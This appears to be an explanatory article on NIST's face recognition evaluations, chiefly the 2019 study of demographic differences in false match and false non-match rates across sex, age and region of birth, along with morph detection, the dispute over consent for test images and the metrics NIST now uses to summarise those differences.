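Ngan came to NIST after working at MITRE, Booz Allen Hamilton and Lockheed Martin. The National Academies biography lists Ngan's publications on tattoos, face masks, morphs, and the estimation of age and gender. Face masks became an urgent subject in 2020, and Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested algorithms written before the pandemic on photographs with digitally added masks. The best algorithms' false non-match rate rose from about 0.3% to about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces.

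A morph is a single photograph blended from photographs of two people. In some countries, applicants supply their own passport photographs, so an accomplice can submit a morph of their own face and someone else's, and both people can then use the passport. Grother gives an example in which one algorithm matched a morph with both contributors, at scores that fewer than one in two million random pairs would reach.

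Software can look for morphs in two ways. It can examine the suspect photograph alone for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or damaged irises. This works well on types of morph the developer has trained it on, and poorly on unfamiliar ones. It can also compare the passport photograph with a live picture of the traveller. A morph resembles the traveller less than a genuine photograph would, whatever tool made it, so this method works better on new types. But it can miss a morph of two people who look alike, or raise a false alarm when the traveller has aged.

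The two-picture method found about four in five morphs when set to raise a false alarm on one genuine photograph in 200. Grother concluded that detection was ready for pilots. Whether it is ready for routine use depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. If 100 of every million travellers carried one, the software would catch about 80 and wrongly flag about 5,000 other people, so officers would investigate more than 60 travellers for each morph found. A pilot would help measure the true rate of morphs. Grother would prefer to have trusted staff or secure booths take every passport photograph, so that applicants could not submit a morph.

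Age estimation has become more important as websites and shops look for ways to check whether customers are old enough. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, Singal (2026) reported that the ranking of algorithms changes with the ages that matter most, the image resolution and the people tested. The algorithm with the smallest average error may therefore not be the best choice for a shop that wants to stop 16-year-olds buying alcohol.

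### The dispute over test images

Accurate measurement requires many photographs. NIST's main collections come from government agencies, which already hold millions of photographs of people taken years apart. The subjects were photographed because they were under arrest, applying for a visa or crossing a border, and did not volunteer for a test of commercial software.

In 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to NIST's tattoo research. Ngan and Grother had built a collection of about 15,000 tattoo images from the FBI, mostly of prisoners and people under arrest, and NIST shared it with outside researchers. The group argued that tattoos often express religious or political beliefs, and that tattoo-matching software could help police sort people by belief. It also said that the researchers had sought ethical approval only after the first major experiments.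 Ngan won an award in 2015 because the collection was open, but this also left the people pictured less protected, since NIST could not fully control what others did with the images.

Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont extended the criticism to faces in a 2019 article in Slate. They wrote that NIST's programme relied on images of exploited children, dead people who had once been arrested, and visa applicants, especially those from Mexico. They objected that none of these people had consented and that companies were profiting from the results. NIST replied that other agencies had collected the images for their own purposes and that it followed the rules protecting human subjects when it used them. It said that the images of exploited children had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security.

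The reply covers custody and legality but largely does not answer the complaint about consent. NIST's publications confirm the use of Mexican visa photographs, and NIST (2021) thanks Homeland Security staff for supplying images for a study of air travel. The department also uses face recognition, so it benefits from tests on photographs of people who had little choice about being in its files.

NIST has a better defence of the main face tests than of the tattoo collection. It keeps the government photographs private and uses them to measure software, so developers cannot train on them. Tests on volunteers alone would be too small to detect rare errors, including errors that harm the groups whose photographs NIST uses. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the labels or learning whether their own pictures are in the collection. NIST could reduce that problem without releasing photographs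 by letting independent auditors inspect the data.

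## Measuring demographic differences in face recognition

A demographic differential is a difference in an algorithm's error rate between groups of people defined by sex, age, race or country of birth. NIST first looked for such differences in 2002, and from 2017 its reports on one-to-one face recognition included results by group. Government customers took more notice after researchers at Georgetown University and MIT wrote about the problem.

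The Georgetown report covered police use of face recognition and possible sources of bias. MIT's two studies tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In one, two products got the sex of black women wrong almost 35% of the time. Grother told Biometric Update in April 2020 that US agencies wanted to know whether the points raised "by Georgetown, and less so by MIT" were valid, and how large the effects were.

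Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka gave NIST's answer in December 2019, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They objected that people were citing the MIT studies as evidence about face recognition, though the studies had tested only software that guesses sex. Such software puts one photograph into a category, whereas face recognition compares two photographs, and a company could be bad at one and good at the other. But they accepted the MIT results as a warning that group membership can matter a great deal and that developers differ.

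### How the study worked

The team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. Most were of good quality except the border pictures, which were worse because officers work quickly and in awkward light.

All four sets recorded sex and age, but only the mugshots recorded race. For the others, the team used country of birth instead, and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ethnicity. Birthplace is still a rough guide, since a country such as Nigeria contains many ethnic groups.

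The team kept each algorithm's threshold the same for every group, because nearly all real systems, such as border gates, use one threshold for everyone. Many academic studies had instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalise their false match rates (FMRs), then compared their false non-match rates (FNMRs). That method hides differences in FMR, which the team found were the large ones.

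In the main one-to-one experiment, the team used mugshots to set each algorithm's threshold to give a nominal FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. Each of the 126 algorithms then compared 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people, which made 195 billion pairs. The team sorted the pairs by sex, age and country and counted the false matches in each group.

### What "10 to 100 times" refers to

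The best-known finding is that false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100 between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. This figure comes mainly from one-to-one comparisons of two different people from the same group. False negative rates differed much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

The table gives results for two of the more accurate algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu. Each figure is the FMR for pairs of men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country.

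| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Somalia | 1 in 150 | 1 in 400 |

Both algorithms performed as intended on Polish men. Imperial's algorithm falsely matched Chinese men about 30 times as often as Polish men, and Somali men about 200 times as often. Yitu's did as well on Chinese men as on Polish men. Its gap was much smaller than Imperial's for Nigerians, but not for Somalis.

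Almost every algorithm had its highest FMR on Somali faces. Grother and colleagues did not identify the cause, but they checked whether bad data could be responsible. The figure for men came from 1.7 million comparisons of 1,974 people, which is enough to measure a rate this high. The effect also appeared when Somalis were compared with Ethiopians. This makes it unlikely that the false matches came from people recorded twice under different names, since both records would probably list the same country of birth. Headscarves might explain some false matches between women, but the men were almost always bareheaded.

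Sex had a smaller effect than region of birth. Women's false positive rates were typically two to five times men's. The two effects multiply, which is how some algorithms reached a factor of 100. In one cluster of results, the false match rate was about 0.00003 for white men, 0.00012 for East European women (four times the rate for white men) and 0.003 for West African women (25 times the rate for East European women).

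False positives were also more common among children and the elderly. When the team set Imperial's threshold to give one false match in 10,000 across all pairs of visa photographs, the algorithm falsely matched about one in 40 pairs of same-sex children aged four or under from the same region. For people over 72, the figure was about one in 100. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates.

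### Algorithms from Asian developers

Like Yitu, several other Asian companies did well on East Asian faces. Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, which are also Chinese, had false match rates close to the intended level, and Toshiba of Japan had relatively low ones. High false match rates for East Asians are therefore not inevitable.

The most likely explanation is training data. Yitu told a meeting in London in 2017 that it had trained on about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. Deepglint, another accurate Chinese developer, still had raised rates across East Asia, so being based in China was not enough. The few algorithms thought to come from India and Bangladesh showed no similar advantage on South Asian faces. Grother's team did not see how developers had trained their software and did not try to establish causes, so the study doesn't show how much training data matters.

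Some developers have tried to correct the imbalance directly. In the Biometric Update interview, Grother mentioned Onfido, which had reduced demographic differences in its face recognition by repeatedly sampling the groups that were rare in its training data.

### False negatives and photograph quality

The false negative results depended heavily on the photographs. In the mugshots, black people had the lowest FNMRs, and Asians and American Indians had the highest. The team warned that this might have nothing to do with race, because the groups could differ in the number of years between each person's photographs. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMRs. The team found that dark-skinned people in those pictures were often underexposed against a bright background.

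On mugshots, the best algorithms had false non-match rates below 0.5% at a false match rate of one in 100,000. Women usually had somewhat higher false non-match rates than men, but among people born in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, men had the higher rates.

Better lighting and cameras should therefore reduce the differences in false negatives. They would have much less effect on false positives, which differed greatly between groups even in well-lit portraits. A buyer can reduce false positives by choosing a different algorithm or by raising the threshold for everyone, though a higher threshold causes more false negatives.

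### Searches of a database

Earlier studies had covered only one-to-one comparison. For one-to-many search, the team built balanced databases of mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One held 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, a second held 500,000 black men and 500,000 black women, and a third held 800,000 black men and 800,000 white men.

Many algorithms had about ten times as many false positives in searches for black women as in searches for black men. But the team could not detect a difference in false positives between groups with a few algorithms, which came from Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. NEC's was also, on many measures, the most accurate search algorithm NIST had tested, so a buyer did not have to give up accuracy to get equal false positive rates.

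A search algorithm can even out false positives by adjusting each score based on the other scores, which a one-to-one system can't do because it has only two photographs.

### Who is harmed by an error

Suppose that, at one fixed threshold, a phone's face recognition algorithm has an FMR of one in 100,000 for one group and one in 1,000 for another. A thief from the same group as the owner would be 100 times as likely to unlock the phone if they both belonged to the second group. Grother and colleagues compare a hundredfold gap to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. False positives harm the owner by making the phone less secure, whereas a false negative only means that the owner has to try again.

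Suppose a shop uses the same algorithm to check customers against a list of 1,000 banned people, all from the customer's own group. If the comparisons are independent, a customer who isn't banned has about a 1% chance of a false match in the first group and about a 63% chance in the second. A false match here harms the customer, who may be thrown out or accused of a crime. A false negative benefits a banned customer and harms the shop.

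NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* cites the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system the company used had produced thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 it banned the company from using face surveillance for five years.

When police search for a suspect without a threshold, the candidate list has a fixed length, so a difference in false positive rates can't lengthen it. An innocent person on the list is at risk if the examiner picks the wrong face. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people's ability to compare faces varies widely and depends partly on the race and sex of both the examiner and the person pictured.

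### How critics and defenders read the report

Joy Buolamwini, a co-author of the MIT studies, welcomed the report. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* quotes her calling it "a comprehensive rebuttal" of researchers and vendors who had said that algorithmic bias was not a problem or had been overcome. Other critics saw the report as grounds to stop using face recognition.

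Buolamwini's reading has good support. Grother said in NIST's announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (2019), that his team had found differentials in most of the algorithms. The case for a general halt is weaker on this evidence alone, because the differences ranged from undetectable to more than a hundredfold. But an agency that has not tested its own algorithm has no reason to assume that its differences are small, and the results are a strong argument for suspending an untested system until it has been tested. Some opponents also object to mass surveillance however accurate it is, and measuring error rates cannot settle that objection.

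The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view. In January 2020 it published a reply by Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro, *The Critics Were Wrong*, which called the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist". The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, cited the reply in its own defence of the technology.

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the association argued that the absolute error rates were low. It pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any race or sex in the mugshots, and that outside Somalia almost all the comparisons between countries were also below 1%. This is true but not very reassuring, because 1% is a lax standard, more than 300 times the FMR that NIST aimed for in the comparisons between countries. At an FMR of 1%, an innocent person checked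 against the shop's list of 1,000 would almost certainly match somebody on it.

The defenders' better argument is that some of the best search algorithms had no detectable demographic difference in false positives. But Deepglint's results show that a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee this. An algorithm can be very good at recognising the same person in two photographs and still give high similarity scores to photographs of different people from one part of the world. Praise for "the best algorithms" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the algorithm it is buying has small demographic differences.

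Grother does not fully agree with either side. In the Biometric Update interview, he said journalists often told him that face recognition is biased, and he would reply, "Which algorithm? Or which system?" and ask which error they meant. His team compared averaging across algorithms to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. They advised buyers to "know your algorithm", preferably by testing it on their own photographs.

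Charles Romine, rather than Grother, presented the findings to Congress in February 2020, as NIST's witness. Romine directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Grother testified in March 2024 to the US Commission on Civil Rights, which was examining the federal government's use of face recognition. The Commission concluded that tests of algorithms alone do not assess a whole system.

That conclusion is right, and NIST had already acknowledged much of it in the 2019 study. Like NIST's other main face tests, the study did not cover cameras or examiners, and it used no surveillance video or internet pictures. A police force could buy an algorithm with equal false positive rates across groups and still treat those groups unequally, for example because its cameras expose dark skin badly or because officers search for members of some groups more often. The algorithm test is still needed,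 because a trial of the whole system would rarely have enough people to measure an FMR of one in 100,000 for each group.

### How NIST summarises the differences now

In 2019, Grother and colleagues admitted that their tests led companies to compete mainly on reducing false negatives overall, and gave them less reason to make false positives equal across groups. NIST said it would start reporting results in a way that encouraged companies to equalise false positives, and in July 2022 it published a report on how to summarise differences between groups in a single number.

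One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For n groups with error rates e₁ to eₙ, it is

max(e₁, …, eₙ) ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose three groups have an FMR of one in 100,000 and a fourth has one in 1,000. The worst rate is only 3.9 times the ordinary mean, which is about 0.00026, but 32 times the geometric mean, which is about 0.00003. With four groups, the worst rate can never be more than four times the ordinary mean, however high it is. But the geometric mean falls to zero if any group has no errors, so each group needs enough data to produce some.

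NIST also uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every group has the same error rate and approaches 1 as the errors concentrate in a few groups. A 2024 international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, requires both measures. Neither measures overall accuracy, since an algorithm that falsely matched 1% of strangers in every group would get a perfect score, so NIST also publishes the error rates.

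NIST's *FRTE Demographics* applies these measures to one-to-one algorithms. It divides people into 50 groups by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, and gives each algorithm's best and worst FMR. It also gives separate ratios comparing women with men, people over 65 with young adults, and East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe. A buyer can therefore see which group a difference affects and how large it is. Singal reported in September 2026 that the differences remained even as the most accurate developers changed (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

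NIST now publishes a similar table for one-to-many search, which it explains in slides updated in December 2025. The test searches a database of about 350,000 adults from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. In one of NIST's examples, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for East European women. But with one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

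These ratios partly reflect who is in the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If nearly all false matches are between people of the same sex and region, and the rate rises in proportion to the number enrolled, the 200-fold gap for East Asian women corresponds to about 60-fold per comparison, and the 19-fold gap for West African women to about 50-fold. The two groups are then at a similar disadvantage, although their published ratios differ by a factor of ten. NIST warns that the ratios do not carry over to other databases, so a buyer whose database has a different mix of people would need to run its own test.
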